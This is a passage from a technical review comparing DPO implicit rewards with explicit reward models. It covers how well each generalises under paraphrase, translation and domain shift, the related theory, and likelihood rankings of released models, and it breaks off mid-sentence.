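Razin and colleagues tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They trained both kinds of reward for five epochs with the same learning rate, and both then ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Any difference on new pairs is therefore unlikely to come from one kind fitting the training data less well.

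To test token-level shift after chat training, Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in the UltraFeedback test pairs with as little word overlap as possible, and separately translate the originals into French and Spanish. The labels stayed the same. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found one that had changed the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as doubtful. The domain-shift tests used mathematics and code.

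The table gives accuracies averaged over the six models and three seeds.

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback, implicit | Trained on UltraFeedback, explicit | Trained on RewardMATH, implicit | Trained on RewardMATH, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 48.4% |
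| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 73.7% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardBench, code | 83.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 60.4% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards in-distribution (75.2% to 64.6%) and under the token-level shift (66.5% to 60.2% over the three rewritten sets). They scored higher in all 18 in-distribution comparisons and all 18 on paraphrases. Under the domain shift, the implicit rewards were more accurate, averaging 72.0% to the explicit models' 62.1%.

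That 10-point lead comes mainly from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit rewards were 22 points ahead. They were 8 points ahead on RewardBench's code pairs and level on RewardMATH. Since RewardMATH also tests mathematics, the result does not show that implicit rewards transfer better from chat to mathematics in general.

After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of reward scored 97% in-distribution. Razin and colleagues treat the RewardBench mathematics pairs as a token-level shift, because the subject stays the same while the wording changes. On these pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, close to guessing. Under the domain shift to chat and code, the explicit models averaged 50.5% and the implicit rewards 51.7%. The implicit rewards did much better on code but slightly worse on all four versions of UltraFeedback, where both kinds scored below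 chance.

Mathematical skill does not easily explain how implicit rewards performed on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. They ranked 74% of the pairs correctly after training on chat but only 52% after training on mathematics. Explicit reward models ranked 51% correctly after training on chat and 99% after training on mathematics. The chat-trained policies may have relied on some feature of the text that happens to correlate with correct answers in this test set.

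Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a single accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Adding seeds or models does not remove this error if they are all tested on the same pairs. The gaps of 10 points or more are probably real, but the differences of 1 to 3 points on the UltraFeedback pairs after mathematics training could easily be due to chance.

Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$, and found the same pattern. The pattern also held when they used the summed log-likelihood without a reference model. They did not test an average log-likelihood like SimPO's.

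They also tried a second kind of explicit reward, which asks the language model whether the response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. After chat training, it scored 71.4% in-distribution, 66.6% under the token-level shift and 61.6% under the domain shift. These scores are close to those of the ordinary explicit models, except that the in-distribution score is lower. The explicit models' better performance on reworded responses therefore does not require an added output layer.

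### The paraphrase test

A smaller experiment shows an extreme case of the effect of wording. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small models on 80 prompts with these responses, then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" (chosen) and "I lean toward nope" (rejected).

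Implicit and explicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly with the original wording, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones.

A reward that had learned nothing useful about the paraphrases would score around 50%. The implicit rewards scored 2%, ranking the paraphrases backwards almost every time, so training had pushed the probabilities of unfamiliar words consistently in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on the particular tokens in a response.

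The choice of wording may have contributed to the complete reversal. During training, only rejected responses began with "My", but in the test both chosen paraphrases did. A reward that had learned to penalise this opening would give the right answer a lower score. This would still be a token-level failure, but different paraphrases might have brought accuracy closer to 50%. The UltraFeedback paraphrases, which are longer and more varied, lowered the implicit rewards' accuracy by only 7 points, about as much as they lowered the explicit models' accuracy.

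### Where the two studies disagree

The studies differ most clearly on in-distribution accuracy. On UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models beat implicit rewards by 2.7 and 2.6 points with the two Gemma models and trailed by 0.1 with Mistral, an average lead of 1.7 points. Razin and colleagues found a lead of 10.6 points on the same dataset. The table compares the relevant parts of their designs.

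| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Epochs | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | Tuned separately | Same for both |
| Held-out accuracy, implicit | 74.8–81.7% | 64.6% |
| Held-out accuracy, explicit | 77.5–82.5% | 75.2% |

With a fiftieth of the data, the explicit models lost a few points and the implicit rewards lost ten or more. This pattern would fit an implicit reward that depends more on particular words, since it should need more pairs to cover enough of them. Five passes over 2,000 pairs also give a policy more opportunity to memorise them than two passes over 100,000. The starting models differ as well, and neither study varied only the number of training pairs, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

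Some of the disagreement over out-of-distribution results is only apparent. The five datasets that Lin and colleagues used contain mostly chat, answers to questions and summaries, and they say their work does not cover code and reasoning. Razin and colleagues found an advantage for implicit rewards only on mathematics and code. Both findings could hold if an explicit reward model does better on unfamiliar chat and worse on unfamiliar mathematics.

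RewardBench is an exception, because its reasoning category consists of mathematics and code pairs like those Razin and colleagues used. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% on this category and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues' mathematics and code scores are in the opposite order, averaging about 63% for explicit models and 78% for implicit rewards. Between the two studies, the explicit scores differ by 20 points and the implicit scores by 7.

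The amount of training data could also explain this. The output layer of an explicit reward model is new and has to learn from the preference pairs alone which directions in the hidden representation indicate quality. Two thousand chat pairs may be too few for it to learn anything that applies to mathematics. If so, the implicit reward's advantage under domain shift would shrink with more training data. This is a guess, and Lin and colleagues' Arena runs complicate it, because the implicit reward was better at reasoning in those runs.

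### Counterexamples and later experiments

An earlier result also favours implicit rewards. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark for style bias, compares DPO policies with explicit reward models trained on the same preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Nectar. The models came from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which trained both types from Tülu 2 13B. On RM-Bench, the DPO policies were more accurate than the corresponding explicit models, which scored between 52.2% and 60.1%.

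This counterexample is useful because its starting model is larger than any in the other two studies. But the explicit reward models scored not far above chance, so the result is stronger evidence that they performed poorly on the benchmark's pairs than that implicit rewards performed well.

The newest experiment supports explicit reward models. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained implicit and explicit rewards from the same fine-tuned Pythia models on about 4,700 single-turn HH-RLHF prompts. They replaced the human labels with ones drawn from a larger "gold" reward model, so they knew the true preference probability for every pair. The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking out the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses.

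Zhang, Zhou and Cai then repeated the iterative DPO comparison with three rounds of labelling. The final win rate, as judged by the gold model, was 72.7% with the explicit labeller and 66.8% with the implicit one, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the chosen responses in the dataset. The explicit labeller also did better in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so this is a useful replication with a different model family and different training data.

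The accuracy comparison may be uneven. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the optimiser settings as identical, but their appendix gives the explicit model a learning rate ten times that of the DPO policy. Both trained for one epoch, only about 73 updates for the policy, and a DPO policy trained for longer might have ranked the responses better. Their formula for the implicit probabilities also leaves out $\beta$, which was 0.05 in training. If they computed the probabilities that way, a log-ratio gap of 20 would give a probability close to 1 instead of 73%. This would make the implicit reward look badly calibrated but would not affect its accuracy.

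They did match the learning rates in a separate test of memorisation, in which they assigned the training labels at random. The DPO policy's training loss fell almost to zero, so it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. The explicit model's training loss stayed near that of random guessing. But explicit models can memorise too. Razin and colleagues' explicit models ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly and only 75% of new ones, so the difference between the two models probably depends on the amount of data and the length of training.

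Zhang, Zhou and Cai also found that a better training signal can improve the implicit reward. They trained a policy on a mixture of the original labels and the explicit model's estimated probabilities, so that pairs the explicit model scored as close had less influence. The resulting policy's implicit reward predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO's, and its win rate was 68.0%, against 63.3% for DPO. Taking the probabilities from another implicit reward worked less well. The reward formula was the same log-ratio in every case, so the formula alone does not explain DPO's lower accuracy.

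The advantage of explicit labels depends on how good the explicit model's training data are. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 30% of the training labels, iterative DPO with labels from the explicit model beat ordinary DPO by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, below ordinary DPO's 37.6%, because each round trained the policy on more of the explicit model's mistakes.

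## Why implicit rewards generalise differently

When an explicit reward model and a DPO policy share a language model, training pairs and loss, any difference in how they rank new pairs must come from how they compute their scores. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because an implicit reward depends on a response's specific tokens as well as its meaning. Other researchers think the implicit reward's task is harder because the same probabilities are used both to write responses and to judge them. The evidence favours the wording explanation, though much of it comes from simplified settings.

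### One training step

Razin and colleagues calculated how a single gradient step on a training pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. In an explicit model, that layer is a vector $u$, and the reward is the dot product $u\cdot h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of prompt and response together. The step changes the new response's reward by

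$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big(h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot h_{x,y_w}-h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot h_{x,y_l}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. A dot product is large when two representations point in similar directions, so the new response gains reward if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The particular words affect the change in reward only through these representations. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so training on "yes" can raise the reward of "certainly".

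For the implicit reward, the last layer is the matrix that turns a hidden representation into a score for every token. The change is then approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_w)\;h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{w,<j}}-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_l)\;h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{l,<j}}\Big]$$

The sums compare every position $k$ in the new response with every position $j$ in the chosen and rejected ones. Each dot product measures how similar the text before one position is to the text before the other. The coefficient $\rho$, which has no counterpart in the explicit model, depends on the tokens at the two positions. For a training response $v$, it is

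$$\rho_{kj}(v)=\mathbf{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j})$$

The indicator equals 1 if the two tokens are the same. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's position, and the final sum, over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

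Suppose that in both positions the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The overlap is about $0.25+0.09=0.34$. If both responses have "yes", $\rho$ is $1-0.5-0.5+0.34=0.34$. If the chosen response has "yes" and the new one has "certainly", $\rho$ is $0-0.3-0.5+0.34=-0.46$. The contribution from the chosen response is negative in this case because raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from "certainly". The more similar the contexts are, the more reward "certainly" loses.

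### A case with one-token responses

The rejected response also contributes, with the opposite sign. Its effect is easiest to see with single-token responses. Suppose that for one prompt "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "Yes", 0.2 for "No", 0.1 each for "Sure" and "Nope", and 0.2 for all other tokens combined. Let $\beta=1$, $\eta g=0.1$, and the prompt's representation have length 1.

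The step raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1, lowers that of "No" by 0.1 and leaves every other score unchanged. Since "Yes" started out more likely than "No", the step adds more to the total probability than it removes. Normalising the probabilities so that they sum to one therefore lowers every log-probability by about 0.02. The table compares the results with those of an explicit model with invented two-dimensional representations.

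| Response | Change in implicit reward | Representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | +0.08 | (1, 0) | +0.20 |
| No (rejected) | −0.12 | (−1, 0) | −0.20 |
| Sure (new) | −0.02 | (0.8, 0.5) | +0.16 |
| Nope (new) | −0.02 | (−0.7, 0.6) | −0.14 |

"Sure" loses implicit reward even though it means the same as the chosen response. It loses exactly as much as "Nope", so the two remain tied. If the policy had started with "No" at 0.4 and "Yes" at 0.2, both new words would have gained 0.02. The explicit model separates them correctly only because their representations happen to be well placed. If "Sure" had been represented close to "No", its explicit reward would have fallen.

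### When the tokens are new

Theorem 2 in Razin and colleagues' paper extends this example from one step to a whole training run. It assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of reward can rank the whole training set correctly. It also assumes that the learning rate is small enough and that the reference model is the policy's starting point. The responses in the test pairs are single tokens that never occur as responses in training.

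Under these assumptions, both rewards eventually fit the training set perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% at every point in training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every pair that a particular vector $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the shortest vector satisfying

$$u^*\cdot(h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l})\ge1\quad\text{for every training pair}$$

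This vector separates chosen from rejected responses with the widest possible margin. If the same direction also separates good new tokens from bad ones, the explicit reward generalises to them.

The 50% consists entirely of ties between unseen tokens. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient updates only those tokens' rows in the final matrix. The rows for unseen tokens stay the same, so normalisation shifts all their log-probabilities equally and they receive equal implicit rewards.

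The same algebra applies to SimPO, because its loss also depends only on the gap, and the average log-likelihood of a one-token response is just its log-likelihood. But SimPO doesn't subtract a reference model's log-likelihood, so unseen tokens don't start with equal rewards. A SimPO policy would keep the starting model's ranking of them, so its accuracy might be 60% both before and after training. In this setting, a SimPO policy could score higher than a DPO policy on new responses even though neither had learned anything about them.

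### What the assumptions leave out

Preference optimisation usually updates the whole network, and some of the effects the theorem omits could help the implicit reward. A step that also changes the prompt's representation moves it towards the row for "Yes" and away from the row for "No". Tokens whose rows resemble the one for "Yes", which may well include "Sure", then score higher too. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that full training adds terms to their equations that depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret. They trained all the parameters in their experiments and still found implicit rewards less accurate on reworded responses, so they conclude that these terms do not cancel the effect.

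The extra terms may still weaken it. On paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs, the implicit rewards averaged 58%, and because the log-ratio starts from ties, only training can raise it above 50%. Real paraphrases also share many tokens with the training data, such as common verbs and punctuation, whereas the theorem requires no overlap.

Implicit rewards can also generalise worse on longer responses than the theorem predicts. In the test with statements of agreement and disagreement, they ranked only 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly, far below 50%. When responses are one token long, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so their effects on two unseen tokens cancel in the comparison. In longer responses, later tokens follow different text, so the effects may not cancel. A paraphrase of the chosen response can then lose more reward than a paraphrase of the rejected one.

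The explicit models' perfect score on the same paraphrases closely fits the theory. Razin and colleagues calculated $u^*$ from the training representations and found that it ranked the paraphrased responses correctly in every case for instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for base models.

Another possible explanation is that implicit rewards depend on representations from the middle of a response. An explicit reward uses the representation of the finished text, while an implicit reward adds up contributions from every position, including those where the meaning isn't yet clear. But explicit reward models trained on the representations at all positions still generalised better than implicit rewards, so this difference does not account for the gap in generalisation.

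Wording does not explain the whole difference, though. If explicit models do better because they cope with rewording, they should have no particular advantage on a new kind of task. That fits with them losing their lead on mathematics and code, but it does not explain why implicit rewards move ahead there. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

### New prompts with familiar responses

Im and Li (2025) prove a more favourable result for DPO in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* Under certain conditions, DPO's implicit reward ranks almost all new pairs correctly after a limited number of gradient steps. Their motivating example is a dataset of prompts that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. A model trained to be risk-averse should answer yes to a statement about safe investments and no to one about enjoying large risks.

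Their mathematical version has $K$ values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. Each value has one cluster of prompts that fit it and one cluster of prompts that conflict with it. The training set has $Q$ prompts from each cluster, or $2KQ$ in total. Prompts in the same cluster have similar representations and the same chosen and rejected responses, each one token long. The directions that distinguish fitting from conflicting prompts are perpendicular for different values. As in Theorem 2, training updates only the last layer.

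Im and Li bound the generalisation error, which is the share of new pairs from the same distribution whose reward margin is zero or negative. This is one minus reward accuracy, with ties counted as mistakes. At a specific early point in training, they show that

$$\text{error}\le 2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

With ten values and 880 training prompts per cluster, the right-hand side is about 5%. With 1,000 prompts it is below 0.5%, but with 500 it is about 75, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. Keeping it at 5% with 20 values takes only about 35 more prompts per cluster, since the number needed grows with the logarithm of $K$. The result also requires that prompts lie close to the centre of their cluster, that representations have at most $5Q$ dimensions, and that each token appears only a few times across the different clusters' responses.

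These sample sizes are not reliable practical guidance. The bound holds only with probability at least $1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\big(-\min(c\sqrt{Q}/5,\;Q^{3/4}/256)\big)$, where $c$ is an unspecified positive constant. For ten values, this expression is negative until $Q$ reaches roughly 160,000, so the theorem, in this form, gives no guarantee at 880 prompts per cluster.

The experiments are better evidence for the general trend. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personality traits, and the reward margins grew more slowly when there were more traits, whether they trained the last layer or the whole network. Test error was roughly linear in the number of traits for three models, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99.

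Their guarantee for new prompts and Razin and colleagues' negative result for new tokens follow from the same equation. With one-token responses, a training pair changes the margin of another pair in proportion to

$$(e_{y_w}-e_{y_l})\cdot(e_{\bar y_w}-e_{\bar y_l})\;\times\;h_x\cdot h_{\bar x}$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 in the position for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. If both pairs have "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected, the first factor is 2, and a similar prompt benefits from the training. If the labels are swapped, it is −2. If the new pair is "Sure" against "Nope", it is 0, and no similarity between the prompts can make up for that.

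In full-size models, the statements of agreement and disagreement showed the same contrast between new prompts and new wording. Ordinary held-out pairs fall between these two cases. Their responses rarely match a training response exactly, but most of their tokens appeared in training. Neither theorem predicts accuracy for such pairs, and Im and Li restrict their analysis to test data from the training distribution.

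Their analysis also applies to other losses on the log-ratio. For IPO and SLiC, only the weight on each training pair changes. The factor for shared tokens stays the same, so replacing DPO's loss with IPO's should not remove the dependence on wording. A related paper, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), extends the finite-step guarantees for this family of losses to training data with wrong or uncertain labels.

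A short training run also limits how far the policy can change. When Im and Li's guarantee applies, no training margin exceeds $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With $\beta=0.1$, this means training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of at most $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If the reference model made the rejected response more likely by a larger factor than that, it is still the more likely response after training. Reward accuracy could therefore be nearly perfect while ranking accuracy remained low.

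### The case that generating is harder than judging

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A filled-in Sudoku grid takes moments to verify but can take an hour to produce. An explicit reward model only scores responses, while a DPO policy uses the same probabilities to rank responses and to write them. If writing well is the harder skill, a policy might need more data than a reward model to reach the same accuracy at ranking.

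Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, developed this idea to explain why, in practice, RLHF with a separate reward model tends to produce better policies than direct training on the preference pairs. This is puzzling because the reward model can't add any information about human preferences that wasn't in the pairs. They also proved that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that explicit and implicit rewards can express exactly the same functions.

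Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models. They trained an explicit reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same pairs as a DPO policy, then used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt. Another round of DPO on the best and worst of these improved the policy with no new human labels. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by a policy trained on the summed log-likelihood without a reference model, and then by DPO's log-ratio. The paper shows these accuracies only in a chart. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many generated summaries.

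This experiment is a rare comparison of two reward formulas under the same type of loss, and adding the reference model lowered accuracy. But the summed log-likelihood may have started above 50% accuracy, so its higher score does not necessarily mean that the model learned more.

To explain why the implicit reward should be harder to learn, Swamy and colleagues treat the policy's token scores as estimates of future reward. Suppose a response can start with word A or word B, and each leads to two possible endings. The finished responses have rewards of 2 and 0 after A, and 1 and 1 after B. Leaving out the reference model and setting $\beta=1$, the best policy scores each word by summing over its endings:

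$$Q(A)=\log(e^2+e^0)\approx2.13,\qquad Q(B)=\log(e^1+e^1)\approx1.69$$

It therefore starts with A about 61% of the time. Setting this probability correctly requires all four rewards, while an explicit reward model can judge one finished response without considering the others. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with response length. Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model that only has to judge responses should learn faster.

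If this explanation is correct, a separate reward model should stop helping when writing is no harder than judging. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the extra round of training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge that has learned those human-written summaries could copy them out, so judging and writing are about equally hard. The extra round of training brought no improvement in this case.

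Both results fit the hypothesis, but they measure the quality of policies after further training, not how accurately the two kinds of reward rank held-out pairs. Cutting summaries to two words also changes their length and the variety of their wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how hard they are to write.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, gives a similar explanation. It reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. Its proposed fix, removing the log-softmax step that turns token scores into normalised log-probabilities, improved the implicit reward.

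That improvement could support either explanation. If the reward becomes a plain sum of token scores, the coefficient $\rho$ in Razin and colleagues' equation reduces to its indicator. A paraphrase would then no longer lose reward through competition for probability, but it still wouldn't gain any just for having the same meaning as the chosen response.

### Ranking cycles without finding them

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can judge accurately without its policy being able to write good responses. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect, and require every correct response to outrank every incorrect one by a margin of at least $\delta$. An implicit reward can meet this requirement even if its policy satisfies

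$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where each side refers to the total probability of all correct responses. To see why, take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio reward of correct responses is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of incorrect ones. If $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A reference model that solves a problem once in $10^{12}$ attempts could become a perfect judge while still solving it only about once in 45 million attempts.

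Razin and colleagues then tested whether training could find such a policy. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known efficient method finds a cycle in every network that has one. They trained implicit and explicit rewards from Pythia-1B on pairs of routes in which only one was a valid cycle. Both rewards ranked every training pair correctly. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, averaged over three seeds. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid cycle for any network in the training or test set.

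Part of the reason may be that errors accumulate when a policy writes a route but not when it ranks routes. A policy can give an invalid route a lower reward if it has become slightly less likely than the reference model to step between unconnected points. But to write a valid route of 20 steps, it has to get every step right. If each step had a 50% chance of being valid, about one attempt in a million would succeed.

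These results refute the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate responses before it can judge them. The agreement and disagreement test also counts against it, because implicit rewards failed on paraphrases even though "I agree" is trivial to write. Wording correctly predicts the outcome of both tests, whereas the difficulty of writing predicts the wrong outcome. The routes are sequences of point labels, presumably the same labels in training and test, so the test routes probably contained no unfamiliar tokens.

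A weaker form of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is still possible. Theorem 1 proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it from a limited number of noisy chat comparisons. The cycle experiment has exact labels and a single rule, so it can't show how much data an implicit reward needs to learn a vague standard such as helpfulness. Under both explanations, the gap should narrow with more training data, which would fit the much smaller in-distribution gap that Lin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback.

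Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing responses may still help to explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. The cycle experiment illustrates this difficulty, since a policy with an almost perfect implicit reward could not do the task.

### Theory from 2026

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a hidden assumption in DPO's derivation, that the best policy under RLHF gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, as in the earlier sky example, where the best policy still gives "green" the higher probability. The failure affects what the policy writes and its ranking accuracy, but the log-ratio still ranks that pair correctly.

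*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines what happens when none of the policies a network can represent expresses the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality, but their proof assumes an unrestricted policy, and a real network can represent only some policies. In that case, DPO can reverse the order of preferences, and the outcome becomes very sensitive to which pairs are in the training data.

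This can happen when a policy can't tell two prompts apart. Suppose annotators prefer response A by a margin of 2 on the first prompt and response B by a margin of 1 on the second, so under the Bradley-Terry model they choose A 88% and 27% of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each prompt, annotators choose A in 57% of them, and the policy learns to rank A higher on both prompts. If 80% of the comparisons come from the second prompt, the share falls to 39%, and the policy learns to rank B higher on both. Either way, it gets one prompt wrong, and more data in the same proportions would not help.

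An explicit reward model that couldn't distinguish the prompts would make the same mistake, so misspecification alone does not explain why the two kinds of reward differ. They can still fail on different data because a policy and an explicit model built on the same network can represent different rewards. For example, with fixed representations and one-token responses, an explicit model can learn from a preference for "Yes" over "No" that "Sure" is better than "Nope", while a DPO policy's implicit reward is the same for both.

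## Released models scored on public preference sets

Most of the experiments so far used policies that researchers trained for the purpose. Scoring released models on public preference pairs takes much less compute, and these surveys cover more models than any controlled experiment. But the models differ in data, size and training recipe, so the results are hard to explain. In these surveys, DPO training barely changed which response a model gave the higher likelihood. The log-ratio rewards of DPO policies did better, but usually not as well as the best explicit reward models.

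### Likelihood rankings before and after DPO

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on samples of up to 1,000 examples from six public datasets. Four of the models they tested had preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, and DPO versions of Tülu 2 7B and Zephyr 7B. On five of the datasets, all four scored about 60% or lower, whether or not each log-likelihood was divided by the response's length.

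The sixth dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, is much easier. With length normalisation, three of the four models ranked 94% to 95% of its pairs correctly. But GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, ranked 82% correctly, so high scores on this dataset are weak evidence of what preference training adds.

The table compares the two DPO policies with the models they started from. The first figure in each cell uses the summed log-likelihood, and the second uses the per-token average. AlpacaFarm contains responses to instructions with votes from several people, and Stanford Human Preferences contains Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

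| Model | HH-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 46.7% / 51.8% | 41.9% / 53.2% | 23.4% / 44.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B with DPO | 46.1% / 51.4% | 42.1% / 53.4% | 23.4% / 45.3% |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% / 49.5% | 41.5% / 54.5% | 23.5% / 43.9% |
| Zephyr 7B with DPO | 46.5% / 50.9% | 42.1% / 54.3% | 23.4% / 42.5% |

No score changes by more than 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 1,000 pairs. Length probably explains why the summed scores for the Reddit comments are so low, since averaging instead of summing raises them by about 20 points.

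Scores on UltraFeedback are even lower, but the test is stricter. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four responses in GPT-4's order, which a random order would match 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. Ranking responses by average log-likelihood, Tülu 2 matched GPT-4's order on 2.9% of prompts before DPO and 2.7% after, even though its DPO training data came from UltraFeedback. Ties in GPT-4's scores may have made an exact match impossible for some prompts.

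DPO may still have taught these models something, since reward accuracy can be high even if every likelihood ranking stays the same.

### The accuracy that perfect training would give

Part of the shortfall is built into the objective, because the penalty for leaving the reference model preserves some of its mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true share of annotators who prefer the chosen response, a policy that optimises DPO or RLHF perfectly satisfies

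$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

When three in four annotators prefer the chosen response and $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 11. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood 8 lower than the rejected one, the ideal policy gives it a log-likelihood 3 higher. If the reference model's gap is 20, the chosen response is still 9 lower under the ideal policy, so the ranking stays wrong.

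Chen and colleagues applied this formula to AlpacaFarm, where $\alpha$ can be estimated from the votes on each pair. They tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, because developers do not always publish the value they used, and took the median result as the ideal accuracy. The tuned models fell short of it by 19 to 59 points. The gap was smallest for Gemma with length normalisation (54% against 73%) and largest for Llama 2 Chat without it (40% against 99%).

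The upper end of that range looks too high. With $\beta=10$, even a unanimous vote, which the calculation treats as 99.9% agreement, only doubles the odds in favour of the chosen response. That would rarely reverse the order of two full-length responses, so the ideal accuracy should stay close to the reference model's, about 42% for Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Yet the paper's lowest ideal figures for these two models are 91% and 90%. At the values of $\beta$ common in DPO, 0.1 or less, the last term is much larger, so a substantial gap probably remains. The formula also assumes training on the test pairs themselves, so a model that learned from other people's preferences could fall short of this ideal even if it was trained well.

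### How far the loss must fall

A second result, Theorem 4.1, gives the exact loss at which DPO corrects a ranking. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio against the chosen response, meaning its log-likelihood for the rejected response minus its log-likelihood for the chosen one. Let $m$ be the policy's log-likelihood for the chosen response minus its log-likelihood for the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$. It falls as $m$ rises, and the ranking becomes correct when $m$ reaches zero. The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly exactly when

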